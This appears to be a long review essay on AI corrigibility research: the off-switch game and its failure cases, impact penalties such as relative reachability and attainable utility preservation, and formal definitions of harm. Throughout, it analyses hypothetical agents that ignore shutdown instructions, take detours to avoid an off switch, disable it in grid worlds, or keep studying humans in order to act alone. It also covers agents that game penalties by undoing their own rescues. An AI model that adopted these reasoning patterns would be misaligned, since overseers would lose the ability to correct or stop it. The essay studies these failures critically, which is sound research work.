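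For the robot to have a reason to defer, it must be uncertain about U, and the human's choice must depend on U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would yield U some of the time and 0 the rest, so the robot could do at least as well by choosing whichever of the two has the higher expected value.

### How often the human can be wrong

Suppose the robot is certain that U is +10, and the human wrongly switches it off 10% of the time. Waiting has an expected value of 9 and acting has a value of 10, so the robot bypasses the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot certain of U has no reason to wait for anyone who might choose wrongly. Their example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

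Most cases lie between these two examples. Suppose the robot believes with probability p, above one half, that U is +10 rather than −10, and the human chooses wrongly with probability e in either case. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, so the robot waits only if e is less than 1 − p, meaning that the human is less likely to make a mistake than the robot. A robot that is 60% sure will wait for a human who is wrong 39% of the time, but one that is 99% sure will wait only for a human who is wrong less than 1% of the time.

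*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any belief about U and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each case. Waiting for the human's decision is better than acting when the harm the human would rightly prevent is larger, on average, than the benefit the human would wrongly block.

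Very small error rates can matter when the robot is already confident. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example from *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. It thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always right. If the error rate is above about 1.2%, booking without asking is better. Errors could plausibly be that frequent, since an assistant can mishear its user and people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves.

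The comparison with free information also fails here, because the theorem about information gives the assistant a reason to listen to its user but not to obey her. With an error rate of 2%, asking and then obeying the answer is worth about 39.7, while asking and then booking the hotel regardless is worth 40.

Neth accepts that an assistant with reasonable initial beliefs ought to overrule an answer it has good grounds to distrust, but points out that safety then depends on those beliefs. The game was attractive because designers did not have to write down the right reward function, but the right initial beliefs are presumably just as hard to write down.

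Designers could try to make the robot less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that extra uncertainty makes a robot safer but less useful, and that it is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### When the robot's design contains an error

In these examples the robot's beliefs are correct, if incomplete. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if programmers make a mistake in the reward function or the prior, the robot's initial set of probabilities. The off-switch game is a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a robot and a human share a reward that only the human knows.

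In Carey's scenarios, a hidden number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the human knows which. A risky action yields 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action yields 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead, and the robot assigns no probability to its formula being wrong. It then takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because it expects at least 2. The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the reward of −50 in those cases lowers the overall average by 2.5. No action yields more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, and the average is negative whatever the human advises.

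Carey then added a shutdown button in several ways. The table shows how a robot with the sign error behaves and which requirements from the 2015 list fail.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides for itself whether to obey a shutdown instruction | Ignores the instruction | Shutting down when told to |
| Programmers hard-code obedience | Shuts down | Nothing |
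| Hard-coded obedience, but a detour avoids the button | Takes the detour | Not preventing a press; building only agents that obey |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a robot with no error, so nobody gains anything | Not causing a press |
| The same, with compensation for shutting down and a small cost for the detour | Passes the button and obeys | Nothing |
| The same compensation, with a small profit from the detour | Takes the detour | Not preventing a press; building only agents that obey |

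If obedience is hard-coded, the human can advise the safe action first and shutdown second. A robot without the error then earns 1, while a faulty one takes the risky action, reaches the button and stops with 0, so the average is 0.9. With the detour, this no longer works because the robot expects the human to give a random instruction occasionally, and it can only be sure of avoiding shutdown by staying away from the button.

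The compensation is a simple version of Armstrong's indifference. Whether it works depends on a trivial change in what the robot loses by taking the detour, and a robot might easily gain from one, for instance by reusing the button's parts. Carey also uses the detour to represent a robot removing its own shutdown equipment, so the requirement about other agents fails too.

The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct, so none of this contradicts it. Carey objects that people need a shutdown button mainly when something else has already gone wrong. A guarantee that holds only if the programmers made no mistakes doesn't cover that situation. Carey chose the numbers to make the failures visible, so they don't show how often such failures would occur.

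Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed a safeguard against errors of this kind. The robot follows orders for a while, checks whether its model predicts them, and defers permanently if the model fails. Carey describes a robot that this check would miss. Its model treats two different actions as one, so it seems to predict the human perfectly. When the robot starts to act alone, it always performs the worse of the two. If the better action was shutting down, the robot never shuts down. Carey suggests a small, separately verified module that can override everything else and that the robot has a slight incentive to keep. Carey thinks this could be compatible with CIRL.

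### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named another limitation in their conclusion. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from what the human does with the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, develops this into a general objection. An AI thinks that one of three goals is the right one. It starts on the first, sees its programmers move towards the off switch, and concludes that the right goal must be the second or the third. Suppose pursuing the right goal is worth 100 and splitting its efforts between those two is worth 50. If the AI shuts down, the humans will pursue the right goal themselves, less efficiently, and achieve 70. The AI therefore prefers shutdown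 to splitting its efforts, but it would do better still to avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal to achieve 100.

Designers can't easily remove this option by making human behaviour uninformative. The AI defers only because it treats human behaviour as evidence about the right goal, which means it can also learn the goal by watching people. If no observation could resolve some of its uncertainty, the AI will maximise the average of the remaining goals, as though it had a fixed utility function.

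*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave (2022), contains a simpler version with 100 rounds and two possible actions for the robot. The robot proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. It would obey in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on, do nothing this round, and propose the other action next. The remedy is to let the human also answer "wait", so that "shut down" means neither action is worth taking. Freedman and Gleave point out that their disobedient robots mostly pause rather than carry out the rejected plan, a much milder failure than Carey's. They also drop the assumption that asking has no downside. A household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be useless, so a sensible one will sometimes act without asking.

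The objection matters if the AI ends up with a wrong goal, since learning and then acting alone would be harmless if the goal were right. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI that is sure humans want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Such an AI would find out people's favourite colour and then carry on making paperclips.

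The post also includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell replied that "keep observing" is itself an action, so the robot would propose it to the human like any other action unless observing was guaranteed to be harmless. He also thought the paperclip example was unfair because it assumes a prior that gives the truth a probability of zero. A prior that was only slightly wrong, he argued, might still lead to 99.9% of the best possible result, probably far more than people could achieve unaided.

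Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking once it expects to learn nothing more, even if it is still uncertain. It can also foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He believes any learning rule people currently know how to state would lead the AI to values far from human ones. An AI with a perfect rule would do what people wanted, but even it would not let them edit the rule.

Alexander concluded that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that it could never correct. That seems right, and the off-switch theorem can't settle the question because it takes the robot's beliefs as given. If Russell is right about the prior, deference is useful while the AI is learning and becomes less necessary afterwards, but if Yudkowsky is right, deference disappears just when people need it. Either way, deference doesn't protect people from a serious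 mistake in the prior.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops this assumption. The human is still rational and both sides still have the same payoff, but each side sees only part of the situation. Nayebi later proved his corrigibility theorem in this version of the game.

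In their first example, an AI has code for deleting a user's files. The code is either legacy or modern, and only the AI can see which. The user's operating system is either version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only the user can see which. All four combinations are equally likely. On version 1.0, legacy code has a payoff of 3, and modern code crashes the computer, for a payoff of −5. On version 2.0, legacy code fails harmlessly, for a payoff of −1, and modern code has a payoff of 5.

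If the AI always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern. So under the best policy for both of them, the AI bypasses the user half the time, even though she is perfectly rational.

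A second example shows that the AI can ask less often when the user knows more. The table gives the value of running each of two types of code on three versions of the operating system. All six combinations are equally likely.

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version, the AI's best policy is always to ask. She refuses on both 1.x versions and agrees on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, always asking yields 7/6, but the AI can do better by running code A without asking and asking only about code B. The user then knows that the code is B and refuses only on version 1.0, where running it would yield −5. This policy averages 4/3, and the AI asks half as often. With only the first digit visible, the same policy would average just 5/6, because she couldn't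 tell 1.0 from 1.1.

Giving the AI less information or letting it send the user one more message can also make it ask less. The rule that always asking is among the best policies holds only when the AI's observations add nothing to what the user knows or when it can tell her everything it has seen. In the 2016 game, the robot's observations add nothing.

Whether these results are worrying depends on the payoff. Within the model, an AI that asks the user less often serves her better. Garber and colleagues worry about cases in which the payoff omits something she cares about, because the AI will then bypass her to maximise the wrong quantity. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

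### What people repeated

Researchers who built on the game generally kept track of its assumptions, since most follow-up papers were meant to relax them. Some of the assumptions were lost when the result reached a wider audience. In *Human Compatible*, Russell called the off-switch problem "really the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems", and according to Neth, he regards the theorem as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI". Russell's slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), sum up the game with the line "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial". The slide does not mention that the human has to be rational, although Russell may have explained this aloud. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he extends the claim to AI systems "of arbitrary intelligence", for which he considers uncertainty about human objectives crucial.

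Russell and Peter Norvig also include the result in their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, writing in the introduction that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective. This is false of machines in general, because an agent that is certain of its goal will also accept shutdown if the reward for shutting down is high enough. The chapter they refer to proves a narrower result about a robot that can ask a woman whether to book her a hotel room and always gets the right answer.

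## Penalties for side effects and the tests they failed

The off-switch game gives people little protection when a robot is badly mistaken about what they want. Some researchers have therefore looked for a safeguard that doesn't depend on getting the goal right. An agent that changes little beyond what its task requires can do only limited damage, even if its goal is wrong. With a general penalty for change, its designers would not have to list every vase, cable and pet it should leave alone.

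Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, which they posted online in 2017, proposed an AI that maximises

U = u − μR.

Here u scores the task, such as filtering spam, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They capped u but not R, so that success at the task could not outweigh an enormous impact. To define impact, they supposed that the AI starts only if a signal gets through a wire, and that there is a tiny chance the signal is blocked. If X is the event that the signal gets through, the AI's impact is the difference between the world given X and the world given not-X.

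Everything has some impact, though. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and then tips a very close election from Bob to Alice. They didn't want this to count, since all sorts of minor events could have swung the same election. They therefore looked for changes that somebody could predict in advance. One proposal, "twenty billion questions", describes the world by a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete set of answers, then

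R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|,

which is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any set of answers. They hoped that no AI could take over the world without disturbing many of these facts.

Taking the maximum can miss a large change. Suppose that without the AI there are 1,000 equally likely sets of answers, and that with it there are 1,000 equally likely sets, all different from the first. Each probability changes by only 0.001, so R is 0.001, even though the AI has guaranteed a world unlike any that would otherwise have come about. Adding questions can make this worse by spreading the probability over more sets of answers. Summing the changes would fix the example, and Armstrong and Levinstein offered the maximum as only one option. Another of their options checks whether X makes much difference to the expected value of any utility function in a large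 set, which resembles a later method called attainable utility preservation.

They also explained why μ is hard to choose. A cautious designer would start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then reduce it until the AI does something useful. But the useful range may be so narrow that one small reduction takes the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no useful range, because even the news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the development of AI. Their list of known problems includes the risk that several low-impact AIs have a large impact together. They had a patch for this risk, but warned that patching ends only "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe".

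### A baseline and a measure of deviation

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, made the idea concrete enough to test. In the revised version of 2019, they split a penalty into a baseline state and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation and β is the weight of the penalty.

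The penalty should stop an agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but let it break eggs for an omelette. Suppose each breakage has a deviation of 0.5, the shortcut through the vase saves 1 point and the omelette earns 20. Any β between 2 and 40 then gives the right behaviour. If the omelette earned less than the shortcut saved, no value of β would work. The method therefore relies on a large task reward whenever the task requires an irreversible change.

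The simplest deviation measure asks how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let N be the number of steps from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N],

where the maximum is over the agent's possible policies. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and one that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, the undiscounted version, only the chance of ever getting there matters. The three measures in the paper are:

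- Unreachability: d = 1 − R(s; s′).
- Relative reachability: d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0). This is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states z in the world.
- Attainable utility: d = (1/n) Σ |V_i(s′) − V_i(s)|. Here V_i(s) is the most that the agent could earn from state s if its goal were the i-th of n other reward functions.

As written, relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility counts gains as well. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures both ways.

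### Sushi, vases and the choice of baseline

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that an agent with this baseline would resist changes made by other people. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and knocking the dish off the belt does not change the length of the agent's route. Eating the sushi cannot be undone, so with relative reachability or attainable utility measured from the starting state, the agent took the dish away from the diner. It scored 0, on a scale where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

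The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. In the baseline the vase breaks, so after the rescue the agent loses points for every step the vase stays whole. If it loses 1 point a step and 18 steps remain, it finishes with 32 points by standing still. If it puts the vase back on the belt and is penalized for only two steps, it finishes with 48. In the experiment, with most versions of the penalty that used this baseline, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then let the vase break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

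*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop agents from undoing their own work to reduce a penalty. After each action, the agent compares the result with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step alone. It is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

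A direct comparison of the two states misses delayed effects. If the agent puts an intact vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that later step, so the agent never pays for the damage. The remedy is a rollout, a simulation of what happens if the agent does nothing from now on. The agent runs one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline, and the vase breaks in only one of them. In the formulas, an average over the rollout replaces the value of a single state:

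RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^k V(s_k),

where s_k is the state after k more steps of doing nothing.

Rollouts can penalize an agent for harm that it goes on to prevent. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout assumes that the agent does nothing after opening the door, so the agent is penalized at once for a broken vase, and closing the door behind it does not cancel the penalty. If the measure also counts gains, the agent is penalized again for closing the door, because saving the vase is a change from doing nothing. Similarly, when an agent considers jumping, the rollout leaves out anything it would do to land.

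Lindner and colleagues therefore distinguish good offsetting, which undoes a means to the task, such as an open door, from bad offsetting, which undoes the result the task was for, such as an unbroken vase. Neither inaction baseline separates the two. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), by Krakovna and others, proposes rewarding an agent for staying able to do tasks it might be given later. It suggests allowing all offsetting but continuing to reward the agent for as long as its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown, which would end the reward. The 2020 paper proves that its method avoids interference in deterministic worlds, but it takes the baseline as given and leaves the choice of one to future work.

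Krakovna and colleagues had also found a flaw in the stepwise baseline themselves. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. A crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. They suggested that "doing nothing" could mean following the road, but such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

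### The box in the corner and the full results

The choice of measure matters as well as the baseline. For example, an agent may have to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back later. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the exact original state is out of reach on both routes. Unreachability has its maximum value of 1 on both, and the agent therefore takes the shorter one. Unreachability would also be 1 whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred.

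Relative reachability does better. Suppose the world has 20 states, all reachable in the baseline. If pushing the box right leaves 18 reachable and pushing it into the corner leaves 8, the deviations are 0.1 and 0.6. With β = 10, the penalty for the corner is 5 points larger, which justifies a detour of a few steps, each of which loses 1 point. DeepMind (2017) published this puzzle as a test for side effects about six months before relative reachability appeared.

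Krakovna and colleagues combined every measure with every baseline. They tested only two of the baselines in a fourth world, where the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reaches its goal.

| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
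| Inaction | Unreachability, discounted | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability, undiscounted | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction | Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Mixed | Pass | Fail |
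| Inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility, gains and losses | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Not tested |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not tested |

The unreachability penalty, when measured against the starting state, passes the sushi test only by accident. The agent can't get back to that state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect its choices.

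No combination of measure and baseline passed all four tests. The paper recommends relative reachability or attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, and undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline. With the last of these, the agent disabled the off switch when the penalty counted only losses in reachability, and broke the vase it had rescued when the penalty counted gains too.

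The failures are more convincing than the passes because of how the penalties were tested. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on what the designer really wanted. A penalty that failed did so even at the best of these values. The agent never saw this score, but the researchers used it to choose β, which the designer of a real agent could not do. The sushi and vase worlds test only for problems that the penalties themselves cause, since an agent without a penalty did well in both. Krakovna and colleagues called avoiding these bad behaviours "a bare minimum" and said there could be others they had not considered.

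### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues based a complete method, attainable utility preservation, on keeping other goals achievable. A factory robot that spills paint makes it harder to achieve many goals that involve a clean floor. If the robot can still pursue a wide range of goals, it can probably also pursue the right one once somebody corrects its instructions.

Let Q_i(s, a) be the most the agent can expect to earn under the i-th auxiliary goal after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward is

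R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 8 and 6 if the robot does nothing. Spilling the paint changes them to 5, 2 and 6, a total change of 11 out of 24. With the paper's default λ of 0.67, the penalty for the spill is about 0.31. If walking around the paint causes a total change of only 0.2, the penalty is less than 0.01. The robot therefore walks around unless spilling the paint would bring it about 0.3 more reward.

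The formula penalizes gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the off switch is a large gain, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize it. Without rollouts, however, the penalty can still be small. If an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 250. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it has a value of 249, so the one-step formula penalizes escaping shutdown by only 1 point. A rollout that compared this with doing nothing until the shutdown happens would give a penalty of about 250.

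Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds, several borrowed from other researchers. The agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to somebody. The full method passed all five tests. Switching to the inaction baseline made it fail the vase test, and counting only losses made it fail the off-switch test. Using the starting state as the baseline made it fail the off-switch and pallet tests. Relative reachability, run with the inaction baseline and counting only losses, failed the off-switch and vase tests.

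That comparison is better evidence for their design choices than for attainable utility itself, because they expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. Their method still has a practical advantage. Relative reachability has to consider every pair of states, whereas their method worked with five auxiliary goals in the crate world. These goals assigned random numbers to states and contained no information about crates or vases.

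The version that passed also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model disabled the off switch unless λ was above 1. But reaching the goal ends the game, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero and makes the reward for finishing 1 − λ. That reward is negative when λ is above 1, so at the settings where this version left the off switch alone, it never finished its task.

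### Larger worlds

SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to their neighbours. The benchmark paper, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), cautioned that impact measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. A few months later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested one in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They trained a small neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number and used that number as their agent's only auxiliary goal. They compared this agent with an ordinary one and with one that received a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state.

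| Task | Side effects compared with the ordinary agent | Task reward compared with the ordinary agent | Simple penalty for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few fragile cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more fragile cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
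| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty prevented more side effects in two of the three static tasks, but failed badly when the world changed by itself. This fits the sushi result, because both penalties compare the world with its starting state. The score for side effects counted only changes to green cells, relative to how those cells would have developed without the agent. The score therefore also depended on someone's earlier decisions about what to protect and which inaction baseline to use.

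In the small grid worlds, extra auxiliary goals had reduced side effects, but here four or eight worked worse than one, and the researchers did not know why. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving. In the main comparison, the researchers tested the agents in the same worlds they had trained them in. When every game took place in a new world, side effects increased but stayed below the ordinary agent's. The researchers advised developers not to "blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty".

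Turner (2022) is similarly cautious in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the dissertation that collects this research. He says that attainable utility preservation reduces an agent's impact, but that he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. He later called it a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal, as his original proposal had done. If he is right, an agent trained on a penalised reward may not have the goal of avoiding the penalty. Armstrong (2020) found in *Subagents and impact measures* that a penalty computed for one agent may not cover other agents it creates.

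### Can a penalty be neutral about values?

Impact penalties are appealing largely because designers would not need to tell the agent what people value. Turner first proposed his method in September 2018. In the discussion that followed, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that no impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let an AI do useful things. Any two of these are possible. For example, a penalty so high that the agent never acts requires no knowledge of human values and prevents every catastrophic plan, but the agent does nothing useful.

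Shah acknowledged that he had not proved this. Turner replied that people should be very cautious about claims covering all possible measures, because it is hard to distinguish "it can't be done" from "I don't see how to do it". He thought such beliefs had held back work on impact measures, and pointed out that he had spent only two months on his own measure. He also argued that his method takes some account of human wishes without having to learn them. If people would switch the agent off for doing something, doing it changes what the agent can achieve, and the penalty increases.

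Shah welcomed this but thought it covered only part of what people want. An agent that knew we wanted it to deflect an asteroid still couldn't do so, because saving the world is a large change. Shah also observed that the method becomes less independent of values the more it relies on approval. He then restated his claim more modestly, as an argument to which anyone proposing a measure should have an answer.

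Lindner and colleagues give an example that supports Shah. In it, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces 10 kilograms of poison and another produces 30 kilograms of oxygen for the same output, the AI chooses the poison. A heavier penalty doesn't help, since it only brings the AI closer to shutting down the plant. Somebody has to tell it that poison is worse than oxygen. The same penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

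By 2021 Krakovna had largely come to agree. On the podcast AXRP that year, she credited the argument to Shah and said that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful. In an earlier discussion, she worried that a measure applied to the real world would mostly register things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. She thought being value-agnostic mattered less than whether an impact measure would be easier to design than a system that learns all human values.

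This seems the better test. The success of random auxiliary goals in a grid world is weaker evidence for neutrality than it looks, because the designer has already chosen the few objects in that world and left out things like air molecules. Armstrong and Levinstein's method also depends on human choices, since somebody has to pick the billions of questions. Neither Shah's argument nor Turner's experiments show how much knowledge of human values a useful penalty would need, and it could be much less than a full account of them.

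### Later use of the formulas

Recent papers vary in how much they take from this work. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites relative reachability as background for language models that use software tools. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the inaction baselines and contrasts them with its own reference value, which it uses to judge performance rather than to constrain behaviour. A flaw in the grid-world formulas has little effect on either paper.

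*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline in an agent that imagines an action's consequences before taking it. The paper explains that a starting-state baseline could penalise changes the agent didn't cause, and warns that the inaction baseline also has problems. Nayebi's ranked utilities for corrigible agents include a version of attainable utility preservation. So researchers who adopted the formulas generally knew about the best-known failures, which had appeared in the same papers as the formulas. Others have added more tests, and Daniel Filan gathered many of them in *test cases for impact regularisation methods*.

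*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) mentions a limit of attainable utility preservation that doesn't show up in the grid worlds. The method protects the agent's own options, which may differ from those of the people around it. In a grid world, a crate stuck in a corner is stuck for everybody. But a robot that locks somebody out of their own office may lose none of its own abilities, in which case it receives almost no penalty.

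The most ambitious reuse is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep the shape of the penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, which may be smaller language models:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where q_i is an overseer's score and a₀ is a cautious default action. The penalty no longer measures what the agent could achieve, and human values can enter through whatever the overseers look for. Overman and Bayati name three limits of the original method. It requires the best achievable value of every auxiliary goal, it has no principled way to choose λ, and it guarantees nothing about how often things go wrong. Their own method adjusts λ after each observed loss, which addresses the difficulty that Armstrong and Levinstein had described with their μ. It also assumes that the default action is harmless, and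 they acknowledge that finding such a default is not trivial in some settings. Because the method controls a long-run rate of violations, they consider it less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, which were Armstrong and Levinstein's main concern.

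## Definitions of harm and the cases they misjudge

An impact penalty counts any large change, whoever it affects. Harm is narrower, because it means making somebody worse off, but defining it also requires choosing what to compare the outcome with. The most widely accepted answer in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an act or event harms a person if she would have been better off without it.

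This account has trouble with simple cases. In one, from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off, and the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have done the same damage.

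In another case, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by this account Batman harmed him, though most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him. Exempting all omissions wouldn't solve the problem, because a neighbour who promised to water your plants and let them die has surely harmed you. Bad acts that prevent worse ones are also a problem for the account. If a thief takes $1 from Bob, and this stops a more ruthless thief from taking $2, the account implies that the first thief benefited Bob.

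Matthew Hanser proposed in 2008 that a person suffers a harm when she loses some of a basic good, or when something prevents her from receiving a benefit. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson object that this definition doesn't connect a harm to its cause, so it can't separate deaths caused by doctors from deaths caused by diseases. Elizabeth Harman's account counts it as harm to cause someone a bad state such as pain, disease or death. This doesn't cover the theft of half of a lottery jackpot, which harms the winner but leaves her rich. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Bradley called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions.

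In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) quote Bradley's verdict but don't accept it. They point out that the draft of the European Union's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and that machines have no informal understanding of harm to rely on.

### Comparing with a default action

Richens and colleagues turned the comparative account into a formula. Let a be the agent's action, x the circumstances, y the outcome and U the person's utility. The analyst chooses a default action ā for comparison. The harm is then

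h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)),

where the sum covers every outcome y* that the default might have produced. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the person would have done better under the default.

Comparing an action with a default deals with the golf clubs case. If Batman owes Robin nothing, the default is for Batman to keep the clubs. Keeping them is then not a harm, because an action can't do harm compared with itself. If Robin had paid for the clubs and a shop assistant refused to hand them over, the default would be to hand them over, and the refusal would be a harm.

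To handle preemption, Richens and colleagues offer a second version of the formula, which counts only some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome. Suppose Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have robbed him. If the analyst ignores the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, the theft counts as a harm. The same choice makes the $1 theft a harm too. Now suppose Alice shoots Bob to spare him from death by torture. The causal model is the same apart from the labels, but Richens and colleagues judge that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. They conclude that the analyst should measure direct harm in the first case and total harm in the second. This gives the right verdict in both cases, but only because the analyst knows the verdict before choosing the measure.

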